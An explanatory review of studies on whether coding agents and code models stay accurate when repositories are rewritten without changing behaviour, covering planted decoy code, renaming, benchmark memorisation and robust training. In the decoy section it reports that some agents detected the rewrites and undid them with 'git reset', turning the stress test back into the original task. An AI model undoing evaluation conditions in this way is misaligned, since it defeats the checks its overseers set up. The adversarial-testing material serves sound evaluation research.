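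## Do coding agents still fix bugs after the repository is rewritten?

A coding agent can search, edit and run code many times before it submits a patch. This could make it more robust than a model that writes one function in a single attempt, because the agent can test its changes and fix its mistakes. But it can also misread code anywhere in the repository, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

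In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud and colleagues rewrote the repository and left the bug report unchanged. They used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Deng, Da and colleagues introduced SWE-bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), and its reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, none among the strongest available by late 2026.

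Each of the four models ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and run the agent loop. Mini-SWE agent offers only a command line and keeps a single continuous history. OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and can pass parts of the job to subagents. With two benchmarks, this makes 16 configurations. The main measure is the resolve rate, the share of runs whose patch passes the tests for the issue.

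### Fourteen rewrites and a random sampler

| Part of the code | Changes |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Swap the branches of an `if` and negate its condition; split `if A and B` into nested `if`s; turn `a < b` into `b > a`; add `not not` |
| Loops | Rewrite a `for` loop with an explicit iterator; unroll one pass of a `while` loop |
| Names and values | Rename a local variable to a synonym; swap the operands of `a + b`; split a string into two joined pieces |
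| Wrappers | Put a block inside an `if` that is always true, or inside a `try` that re-raises every exception |
| Dead code | Add an unreachable block; add an unused variable holding a string from the bug report; add a method that does nothing, named after one in the bug report |

These rules need more care in a repository than in a single function. For example, swapping the operands of `a + b` is safe for numbers but not for strings, so the rule applies only if a type-inference tool can establish that both operands are numbers. Every rule leaves the code unchanged wherever its conditions can't be confirmed.

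Mahmud and colleagues checked the rules against the tests of three projects (SymPy, sqlfluff and xarray), applying each rule alone at every possible site. They did not repeat this check on the variants they gave to the agents, which combine several rules and mostly come from other projects. If a combination broke a repository, they would have counted the damage as a failure by the agent.

A random sampler builds each variant as follows:

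1. Choose three of the 14 changes.
2. For each change, draw a probability between 0 and 1 and include each source file with that probability. Always include the files that the developers' own fix modified, and never touch the tests.
3. In each included file, apply the change at 70% of the possible sites.
4. For the two changes that reuse words from the bug report, choose up to five words and limit the change to ten files, not counting the files in the developers' fix.

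A typical variant alters about 7% of the lines. The sampler has no information about the agent's performance, but it uses the developers' fix and the bug report, so its changes are more likely to hinder the agent than changes at random places.

### One run for each variant

Agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, testing each agent and setting on the whole benchmark ten times. For the same agent and setting, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, partly because the software that runs the models rounds and batches its calculations differently each time.

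To average out this noise, Mahmud and colleagues used 20 runs on the original and one on each of 20 variants. Running the agent four times on each of five variants would take the same number of runs but give a less precise average. Let p_V be the chance that the agent resolves variant V. Write σ² for the variance of p_V across variants, and ν for the average of p_V(1 − p_V), which measures the agent's own randomness. With R runs in total and K runs per variant, the variance of the estimated average is

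$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

This is smallest when K is 1, because a run on a new variant gives information about the variants as well as the agent, while a repeated run gives information only about the agent.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on half of all variants and in 50% of runs on the other half. Its average success rate is 70%, the variance between variants (σ²) is 0.04, and the average variance between runs on the same variant (ν) is 0.17. One run on each of 20 variants estimates the average with a standard error of 10 points. Ten runs on each of two variants give a standard error of 17 points, because both variants might be easy or both hard.

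The drawback is that one run can't show which variants are hard. Requiring success on all 20, as ReCode's worst-case scores do, wouldn't make sense either, because the probability of at least one chance failure grows with each variant. The study therefore measures only average robustness.

### Small drops and higher costs

The table gives averages over the four models, in percentage points, and the model with the largest drop in each group.

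| Benchmark | Scaffold | Resolve rate, original | Mean drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
| Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 | 6.7 (Opus) |
| Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 | 4.2 (Kimi) |

The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations and rose by less than a point in the other three. In six configurations, the 95% confidence interval for the drop excludes zero.

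Costs rose more consistently than failures. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, token costs rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, they rose by 9% to 13% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. The number of steps never rose by more than 10% on Verified, so much of the extra cost came from longer steps. Part of the increase occurred because the rewrites add lines, so an agent that opens the same files has to read more text.

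With mini-SWE agent on Verified, Opus took fewer steps after the rewrite on every one of the 28 tasks, about 20% fewer on average, while its output per step roughly doubled. On Pro, its steps fell by only 1%. The drop on every Verified task is odd because random rewrites should affect some tasks much more than others. It could come from an unnoticed difference between the two batches of runs, although Mahmud and colleagues report that the settings were identical.

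### Could chance explain the drops?

Six of the 16 intervals exclude zero. If the rewrites had no effect, fewer than one would do so on average, so this is good evidence that the rewrites have an effect in at least some configurations.

The results for single tasks are much less clear. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration have intervals that exclude zero, and some of those 14 are improvements, including one of 55 points on a task from the plotting library seaborn. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than 22 such intervals (5% of 432), because false alarms are rare on tasks that the agent nearly always solves. With 20 runs of each kind, an interval excludes zero only when the change is about 25 points or more, so the count of 14 is weak evidence for or against an effect on single tasks.

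The resolve rate fell in 144 combinations, rose in 79 and stayed the same in the rest. If falls and rises were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten thousand experiments.

Three of the 26 tasks account for most of the largest drop, which was 6.7 points for Opus with mini-SWE agent on Pro. Those three lost 50, 40 and 35 points, contributing 4.8 of the 6.7 points, and the other 23 lost about 2 points on average. The study's confidence intervals treat the tasks as fixed and cover only the randomness of the runs. An interval for predicting the drop on new tasks, treating these 26 as a random sample, would extend at least 5 points on either side of 6.7.

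The 50-point loss is also hard to attribute to the rewrites. It occurred in Element Web, a chat application written mostly in TypeScript, and the 14 rules change only Python. SWE-bench Pro includes several languages, and Mahmud and colleagues accepted any repository with at least one suitable Python file. The agent's searches could still have turned up a string planted in a Python script, but the rewrites can't have changed the TypeScript code. Without this task, the mean drop falls to 5.0 points.

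### Is there a stable ranking?

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. On Verified, Qwen lost the fewest points of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2) but the most with OpenCode (5.5). MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode.

Noise could produce many of these reversals. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the full 500-task benchmark, or 4,500 attempts, and that detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36 runs. Each configuration in Mahmud and colleagues' study had 560 attempts on the original Verified repositories and 560 on the variants, so chance alone could move a measured drop by about three points in either direction. Qwen's 5.3-point difference between scaffolds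 may be real, but MiniMax's 2.2-point difference is well within the noise. The study's data don't support a single ranking, but they don't show that the true ranking changes either.

The same caution applies to the finding that the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, is more robust. On Verified, the gap between the scaffolds is only half a point, and it reverses when Qwen is excluded, with average drops of 1.7 points for mini-SWE agent and 0.7 for OpenCode. The evidence is better on Pro, where Opus accounts for nearly all of mini-SWE agent's total drop.

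The ranking of models by resolve rate hardly changed. The only models to swap places were MiniMax and Qwen when run with OpenCode on Pro, where they had been 0.2 points apart.

### Tasks that the agent had already solved

The way Mahmud and colleagues chose their tasks may also have exaggerated the drops. To make sure the tasks were solvable, they picked only those that Opus had solved in the original repository. This favours tasks whose original layout happens to suit the agent.

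In the earlier example, the agent resolves half of the equivalent versions of a repository 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Suppose the original is equally likely to be in either half. Among tasks that the agent solves once in their original form, 64% have an original from the easier half, because the agent is more likely to solve those. The expected resolve rate on the originals of these tasks is 76%, while the average over variants is still 70%. The experiment would find a drop of nearly 6 points even though, across all tasks, the originals are no easier on average than the variants.

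Running the original version 20 more times doesn't remove this bias, because those runs use the same favourable layout. A drop caused by this bias would still show that the agent is sensitive to how code is written, but not that rewriting makes repositories harder in general. Tasks the agent originally failed might become easier after rewriting. The bias should be strongest for Opus, the model used to choose the tasks, and Opus had the largest drop.

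### Planted decoys

Some of the 14 changes resemble ordinary refactoring, such as swapping the branches of an `if`, but the two that reuse words from the bug report don't. If a report mentions a method called `parse_date`, the sampler may add a method of that name to an unrelated class, with a body that can never run. A search for `parse_date` then returns the real method along with several decoys. Splitting a string means that a search for the whole string no longer finds it.

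Developers leave dead code behind, and real repositories often use the same word in many places, so an agent needs to tell relevant search results from irrelevant ones. But a refactoring done before the bug report was written can't have deliberately copied the report's words. Mahmud and colleagues intend these changes as a stress test.

A random choice of three of the 14 changes includes at least one kind of decoy 40% of the time. The study doesn't compare variants with and without decoys, so it's unclear whether the average drop comes mainly from decoys or whether ordinary refactoring would also cause it.

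The limit of ten files exists because agents often noticed the decoys when there were too many and restored the original code with `git reset`. Some agents did this even with the limit, which turns the variant back into the original task and reduces the measured effect. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes much less conspicuous decoys, which are fake vulnerabilities planted as a defence to waste the effort of agents looking for real ones. Each fake follows the repository's own types, naming style and call structure, and is attached to code that handles real input.

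### What went wrong in the logs

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 logs, most of which they chose because something unusual had happened. The logs show ways that agents can fail, but not how common each one is.

In one log from Openlibrary, Opus searched for a word from the bug report and was misled by unused strings containing it. Two of the three largest losses also occurred in Openlibrary, which fits this explanation. In a run on the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax found the rewrites in the latest commit and reverted them before fixing the bug. In another qutebrowser run, Opus simplified the rewritten conditions as part of its patch, which took effort and gave it more chances to break something.

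Kimi failed on pytest at the checking stage. A test failed, and the code the test referred to contained a split string in a log message. Kimi attributed the failure to the split string rather than to its own edit and submitted an incorrect patch.

Some failures were unrelated to the rewrites. One issue in NodeBB, a forum program, required a change that breaks an existing test but ruled out altering the tests. Qwen, Kimi and Opus all repeated themselves without making progress, while a successful run made the requested change and ignored the failing test.

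### Random changes and a guided attacker

A guided attacker could lower the resolve rate by at least as much as random changes do on average, because the resolve rate on the worst variant can't be higher than the average across variants. In the example with two kinds of variant, the average resolve rate under random sampling is 70%, but an attacker who can observe the agent's results would choose a variant with a rate of 50%.

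An attacker may not need many runs to find a hard variant. If the attacker tried 20 variants once each, about six runs would fail, five of them on hard variants. Rerunning the variants that failed would soon identify most of the hard ones. But the bound applies only to an attacker with the same set of changes. It isn't a lower bound on the harm from everyday refactoring, which doesn't plant decoys or target the files that need fixing.

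*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much more harm the worst rewrite can do than the average one. Agents had to find a vulnerability in a C or C++ repository and produce an input that triggers it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code. Six standard rewrites lowered this to 49.7% on average. Inserting dead code lowered it only to 53.3%, and reformatting raised it slightly, but renaming identifiers lowered it to 23.3%. An attacker who tried all six and kept the most harmful would lower the success rate by 40 percentage points, about three times the average drop.

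### Other studies of agents

Zhu and colleagues also tested the 21 kinds of rewrite most common in public commits, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. They had a language model apply them, then ran the repository's tests and checked that the vulnerability was still there. These rewrites lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 36.8% on average, a larger drop than the standard rewrites caused. In about 80% of the failed runs they examined, the agent stopped with an input that triggered nothing, and in the rest it ran out of budget.

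These drops are far larger than those in bug fixing, probably in part because the task is different. A bug report describes the problem, while Zhu and colleagues' agents received only the code. The results also seem to come from few tasks, since most of the reported rates are consistent with ten tasks run three times each. Like Mahmud and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that an agent had already solved in the original code. On four of the tasks, they also applied some of the changes in reverse, for example by copying shared functions back into the places that call them. Success rates fell after these reversed changes too, which would be expected if the selection had favoured original code that suited the agent.

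Agents had been tested on rewritten code before Mahmud and colleagues' study, which they describe as, to their knowledge, the first systematic one of its kind. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues, February 2026) proposed testing agents on families of equivalent hacking challenges. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, July 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 25 Java tasks, with ten runs on each version. The rewrites renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task and updated the task description to match. Some also changed the control flow and reordered methods.

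Neither agent's average score changed significantly. Codex's scores stayed within 1.3 points of the original, and Claude Code's rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Average costs changed by at most 7%. But Drăgoi's score is the share of tests that pass, including tests that passed before the fix. A patch that compiles but doesn't fix the bug could score highly, so a steady score is weaker evidence of robustness than a steady resolve rate.

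Newer models have done well on a smaller version of the problem. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) put one-line faults into short Python programs and asked agents to find the faulty line without running anything. Rewriting the programs lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for Luna 6 and 0.9 for Qwen 3.8, while Sol 6.1 found 99.9% of the faults either way. Renaming and dead code had almost no effect. The two sets of changes that rewrote loops and added double negations lowered Luna's and Qwen's accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and in about 70% of the new errors the agents blamed a doubly negated condition. Mahmud and colleagues' 14 changes include both kinds.

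Drops on whole repositories can be larger than Mahmud and colleagues found. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) applied a different set of meaning-preserving rewrites to SWE-bench Verified, and pass@1 fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the repository and locating the relevant code, rather than editing or testing it.

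## Why does a change of names or layout affect the result?

In one SWE-bench Verified issue, the Python web framework Django generates methods named on the pattern `get_FOO_display()`, which overwrite any versions the programmer has written. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes an agent fixing this bug twice. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display`, found the right file straight away and finished in 37 actions. In a copy where the pattern had become `render_FOO_label` and most other names had also changed, it needed 217 actions to reach the same patch.

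There are at least four possible explanations. The agent may remember this bug, or where Django keeps such code. It may use words like "display" as clues to what the code does. It may be bad at working out what code does without such clues. Or the new names may slow down any reader, including an experienced programmer. Researchers interpret the same kind of test differently. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* treats a lower score mainly as a sign of familiarity with the original, while *RepoMirage* (2026) uses behaviour-preserving changes to test how well agents reason about a whole repository. Good evidence supports both memory and reliance on names, but it's unclear how much each contributes to the losses on whole repositories.

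### Four levels of rewriting

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* changes a task at four levels:

1. A language model rewords the issue, a second model checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. A translator replaces the names of the repository's own files, modules, classes and functions, word by word. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, for example, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names as well. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.
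3. A program shuffles the functions, classes and methods within a file, keeping any order that Python needs, such as a base class before the classes built on it.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form with the same behaviour.

The second level leaves the repository unchanged. The translator renames everything the agent reads, including the issue, and converts the agent's commands back to the original names, so a search for a word from the issue can still find the matching code.

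For the third and fourth levels, the researchers ran each task's tests and kept a rewrite only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. The second condition ensures that the rewrite hasn't fixed the bug by accident. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level.

The agents ran in the mini-SWE agent scaffold on three randomised versions of each task. The table gives the average pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified.

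| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the largest loss, falling 14.4 points from 56.7% to 42.3%. The researchers tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of leakage into training data.

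Replacing names caused the largest loss. On its own, it accounted for 57% of the combined loss for GPT-5.4-mini, 88% for GPT-5.1 and all of it for DeepSeek. It also raised DeepSeek's actions from 46 to 98 per task. But the levels aren't quite comparable, because the new names cover the whole repository, while the third and fourth levels change only files or passages that the developers' fix edited. Reordering every file might cause a larger loss.

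Rewording the issue had almost no effect when the information stayed the same. *Saving SWE-bench* (2025), by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, turns formal issue reports into more realistic user requests. This changes the information as well as the wording if the request leaves out details such as an error message or the steps to reproduce the bug.

### Remembering the fix or knowing the project

Models have memorized some of these tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to a pattern for checking usernames, including its line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code that a fix had removed.

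Models can also use such memories while solving a task. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter "maybe" around version 4.1 or 4.2. The original names matter a lot here because a model can't guess an unstated name from the issue alone.

These selected examples don't show how common recall is. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, people revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and judged whether its answers contained details it hadn't been given. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the issues, and recalled parts of the fix or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure probably overestimates how often the models remembered an issue, because naming an affected file could count as recall, and a model that knows Django well can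 often guess the file.

The researchers tested whether rewriting makes tasks harder by giving GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues created after its release. The model scored 17.27% both before and after all four changes, which they take as evidence that the rewritten tasks are no harder. This result also makes it less likely that errors in the translator caused many of the losses on the older issues.

But 17.27% of 110 is only 19 solved issues. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of the issues it had solved, and the same share of 19 would be four or five. If four losses had been offset by four gains, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between one pair of runs would extend five or six issues in either direction. The control therefore can't rule out a loss as large as the one on Verified. The 19 issues may also be unusually easy ones that the agent could solve under any names, and the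 control covers only one model.

The number of actions is better evidence for the familiarity explanation. All four changes together raised the number of actions GPT-5.4-mini took by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer issues. If new names made code much harder for any reader to find, searches should have become much longer on the newer issues too.

It is unclear what the agent was familiar with. A new issue can come from an old project, and the researchers noticed that costs rose more in popular, long-established repositories. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from knowing the project rather than the fix. A programmer who has used Django for years has the same advantage, which is useful when an agent works on Django. It won't help with a company's private code, so a score on Verified may overstate how well the agent would do there.

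Two other comparisons suggest that memory of the fixes is not the main cause. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 25% of its solved issues among the 300 with the strongest signs of leakage, hardly more than GPT-5.4-mini lost on the full benchmark. Mahmud and colleagues' agents also lost more on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, although OpenAI found that leakage in Pro was rarer and less severe. Both are weak evidence, because the first compares different models and the second involves little renaming.

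### Names as clues to meaning

In Django, a `QuerySet` represents the results of a database query. Renaming it `LedgerSuite` makes the name unfamiliar, but also hides that meaning and suggests accounting. The change therefore tests the effects of both an unfamiliar name and a misleading one, and possibly others.

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of uninformative names separately from that of misleading ones. They gave half-written HumanEval functions, without the descriptions, to four models from 2024 or earlier. One version used placeholder names such as `func0` and `var1`, and another used names from an unrelated piece of code. The table gives pass@1.

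| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Unrelated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Placeholders remove the familiar names just as completely as unrelated names do. If the models had mainly been using the original names to recall HumanEval solutions, both changes should have lowered scores by about the same amount. But placeholders had little effect, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved slightly, while unrelated names lowered every score by 17% to 34%.

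The models' errors also matched the misleading names. Shen and colleagues showed the models a piece of code and asked them to choose between its correct description and a description of the code from which the unrelated names were taken. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and with placeholders, but only 76% of the time with the unrelated names. This is strong evidence that models use names as clues to meaning, and it suggests that a misleading name like `LedgerSuite` could do more harm than a neutral one like `Class7`.

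The effect was much smaller when nearby code determined the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the types of 317 variables, which could all be inferred from the surrounding lines. Changing a variable's name changed accuracy by at most about three points, and sometimes improved it. Models can also recognise algorithms from their structure. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), the share of implementations that models found fell by only 4 to 5 points when names were random.

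Programmers also use names as clues. Shen and colleagues cite studies in which descriptive names helped people find certain bugs faster and misleading cues gave them false first impressions. Some loss of performance after renaming is therefore normal for any reader. To find out how much loss is normal, researchers would need to have programmers work on the same renamed repositories as the agents.

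### Separating memory from the cost of new names

In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) controlled what the models had seen. The tasks are to write specifications in TLA⁺, a language for describing how a system may behave over time. A model checker, a program that explores every state such a system can reach, confirmed that each renamed reference solution still had the required properties.

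They divided 111 tasks into two halves and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each half, so that one copy had seen any given task and the other hadn't. They did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and with Gemma 4 31B. If c is the score on the original task and r the score on the renamed one, the part of the loss that comes from the extra training is

$$(c - r)_{\text{seen}} - (c - r)_{\text{unseen}}$$

Suppose renaming lowers the score from 40% to 25% on seen tasks and from 20% to 15% on unseen ones. The loss is 15 points on the seen tasks, but 5 of those would have occurred without the training, so only 10 come from memory. (These figures are made up.)

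In the experiment, training raised the likelihood that the model assigned to the reference solution, and renaming removed about half of that gain. So renaming disrupts memory, but a model can still benefit from having seen the original version of a renamed task. Renaming also lowered scores on unseen tasks, by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. This loss can't come from the fine-tuning, but some of it could still come from memory, because either model may have seen these public specifications during its original training.

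Bisharat and colleagues also found a cause in the benchmark's checker, separate from how a model reads code. The checker requires certain names, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description omits at least one of them. One task requires a property called `TypeOK`, a conventional name that a model might well guess, but after renaming the checker requires `Octvcq`, which no model could guess.

With this checker, renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28% to 18% and GPT-5's from 9% to 7%. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the same answers by the behaviour they describe, ignoring the names, the loss shrank to about 3 points for Opus and to zero for GPT-5.

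SWE-bench tests also sometimes require unstated names, such as `edit_only`, so grading could explain some of the loss in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. The effect should be smaller than in *ALIAS*, because most SWE-bench fixes change existing code.

### Predicting what a program returns

Names shouldn't matter when a model predicts a program's output, because they don't affect the answer. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Names Disappear* with four kinds of renaming. They used 37 complex tasks from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and 96 solutions to programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The table averages their pass@1 results for GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

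| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings that look alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Words from another field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |

The look-alike strings harmed performance most. People would also struggle to tell such names apart, so this result supports the explanation that some changes make code harder for anyone to read. On LiveCodeBench, misleading names did less harm than placeholders, the reverse of what Shen and colleagues found for code completion. A model that must give an exact output may have to follow the code even when the names are misleading.

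Le and colleagues then tested directly for memorized answers. They gave the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs, and counted how often a model answered with the old output from the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names, five times with look-alike names and three times with misleading names, while DeepSeek V3 never did. So names can trigger a remembered answer, but these cases seem too rare to explain all of Llama's 24-point loss under look-alike names, which is about 23 of the 96 programs.

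In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) ran a larger experiment with 14 models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. They changed the structure of the programs by swapping operands, swapping the branches of conditions, converting loops and adding dead code. Separately, they renamed the variables, using common names from 50 large Python projects. They also tested ten new inputs for each of 684 unchanged programs. The table gives accuracy for the three commercial models.

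| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Structure changed | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Variables renamed | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| New inputs, same code | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Same code and inputs, new instructions | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original benchmark and between 76% and 80% in every other test. The test in the last row used the original programs and inputs and changed only the instructions, which asked the model to keep track of types and report any error the program would raise. Harder names or structure therefore can't explain this drop. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 had memorised many of the benchmark's answers and recalled them only when the question came in its usual form.

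Spiess and colleagues do not determine the cause of the drop. They found that the new instructions made GPT-5.2 wrongly predict an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, which accounts for only a small part of the drop. An unnoticed difference in settings between the original run and the others could produce the same pattern. They also used each model's default settings, so the three models may have done different amounts of reasoning before they answered.

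New inputs and new instructions hardly affected GPT-5 Nano, so memory doesn't explain its results. It lost 9 points when the structure changed, which suggests that it follows unusual code less well. Gemini 3 Pro lost little in any test. It gave the right output for every input tested on 97% of the programs, so it can evidently follow short functions whatever the variables are called.

GPT-5.2 managed this on 56% of the programs. If its errors had been spread evenly over programs and inputs, it would have done so on only about 10%, so its failures were concentrated in certain programs.

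Accuracy across all 14 models also fell as runs got longer, from 59% on the simplest runs to 34% on those where the program made more than 27 decisions, such as whether to repeat a loop. This supports the view that many models follow program behaviour poorly. However, the longer runs came from fewer and different programs, and 11 of the 14 models were open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

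### Can sensitivity measure memorisation?

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used perturbations to estimate how much eight open code models had memorised from 19 benchmarks. They assume that performance falls abruptly after a small change if the model has memorised an answer, and gradually if it has learned the underlying pattern.

For each task, they made five increasingly strong perturbations. For written task descriptions these were paraphrases, ordered by their distance from the original. For code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables. The model answered each version three times. If s_j is the average score at level j, the sensitivity is the largest fall from one level to the next:

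$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(s_j - s_{j+1})$$

One of the paper's formulas uses the distance from a reference answer instead of the score. Read literally, the formula would measure the largest improvement, but the algorithm printed beside it uses performance.

On the APPS programming problems, StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code generation benchmarks. According to Djiré and colleagues, StarCoder's training data included APPS, so memorization is a plausible cause. But the training data also included another of the benchmarks, CodeContests, and StarCoder's sensitivity there was not similarly high, so training on a benchmark doesn't always produce high sensitivity.

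Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can mean the model lacks the knowledge to solve the changed version, rather than that it memorized the original. On the task of writing tests, scores were 0.4 to 0.7 for all the models, which Djiré and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task.

Random variation also raises the sensitivity score, because the formula keeps only the largest drop. Suppose answers are marked right or wrong, and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, whatever the wording. With six versions and three answers to each, its sensitivity score would average about 0.5. The real effect is probably smaller, because the study used a low temperature and measured how much answers differ from a reference instead of marking them right or wrong.

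The most surprising results were low sensitivity scores on two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of leakage. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. It was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of publicly reported vulnerabilities and their fixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general patterns from this code, but they also raise the possibility that a model that has seen the same code very many times may still recognise it after a few variables change. However, a model that called every function vulnerable would also have a sensitivity of zero.

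## Can training, prompting or reasoning make generators more robust?

Developers can retrain a generator on altered examples, warn it in the prompt, clean up its input, or have it reason before it writes code. The evidence so far is strongest for retraining, but most of the measured gain comes from better handling of dead code and blank lines. Warnings and reasoning help with some models and some changes, and hurt with others.

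### CodeFort

In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained three sizes of CodeGen to withstand ReCode's changes. Syntax changes also reduced the accuracy of newer models, by 93% for StarCoder and 84% for WizardCoder on ReCode's strict score.

If a variable in a half-written function is renamed, the correct completion must use the new name too, so CodeFort renames the variable throughout the training example. A typo in the docstring doesn't require changing the completion.

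Generators also learn to predict every token of their training text. If the text contains typos and dead code, the model may learn to write typos and dead code. CodeFort leaves those tokens out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, m) = -\sum_{i\,:\,m_i \neq F} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here m_i = F marks a token that comes from a typo, dead code or another change that leaves the completion alone. The model still reads these tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. The whole method works as follows:

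1. Take programs from The Stack, a large collection of public code. For a quarter of them, make a second version with up to two random changes from ReCode.
2. Record which tokens differ between the two versions.
3. Train on both versions, using the loss above for the altered one.
4. Wherever the two versions share a token, penalise the model if it predicts that token differently in each. This technique, adversarial logit pairing, comes from work on classifiers.
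5. Hide a random 10% of variable and function names and penalise the model if its predictions change.

The table compares this with two simpler kinds of training. "Ordinary code" means further training on unmodified code from The Stack. "Plain augmentation" only replaces a quarter of the examples with altered versions. Robust Pass is the average over ReCode's four groups, with ten versions per change instead of the usual five. All figures are percentages.

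| Further training | 350M, pass@1 | 350M, Robust Pass | 2B, pass@1 | 2B, Robust Pass | 6B, pass@1 | 6B, Robust Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 4.3 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 44.3 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary code | 23.7 | 7.5 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 47.3 | 20.2 |
| Plain augmentation | 24.1 | 10.6 | 38.8 | 22.9 | 45.3 | 28.1 |
| CodeFort | 24.7 | 12.5 | 38.3 | 23.2 | 45.5 | 29.6 |

Plain augmentation accounts for most of CodeFort's improvement over training on ordinary code: 84% on the largest model, 96% on the middle one and 63% on the smallest. The danger of teaching a model to write typos seems to have been modest, since leaving the typo tokens out of the loss raised the smallest model's Robust Pass only from 10.6% to 11.1%.

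The gains were also uneven. For the 6-billion-parameter model, Robust Pass rose from 2.6% to 27.7% for syntax changes and from 35.8% to 44.9% for format changes, compared with ordinary code. It rose by only 3 points for docstrings and by less than half a point for function names. Nearly all of the syntax gain came from dead code, where the score rose from 3% to 41%. Scores for converted loops, swapped operands and renamed variables rose or fell by about a point at most.

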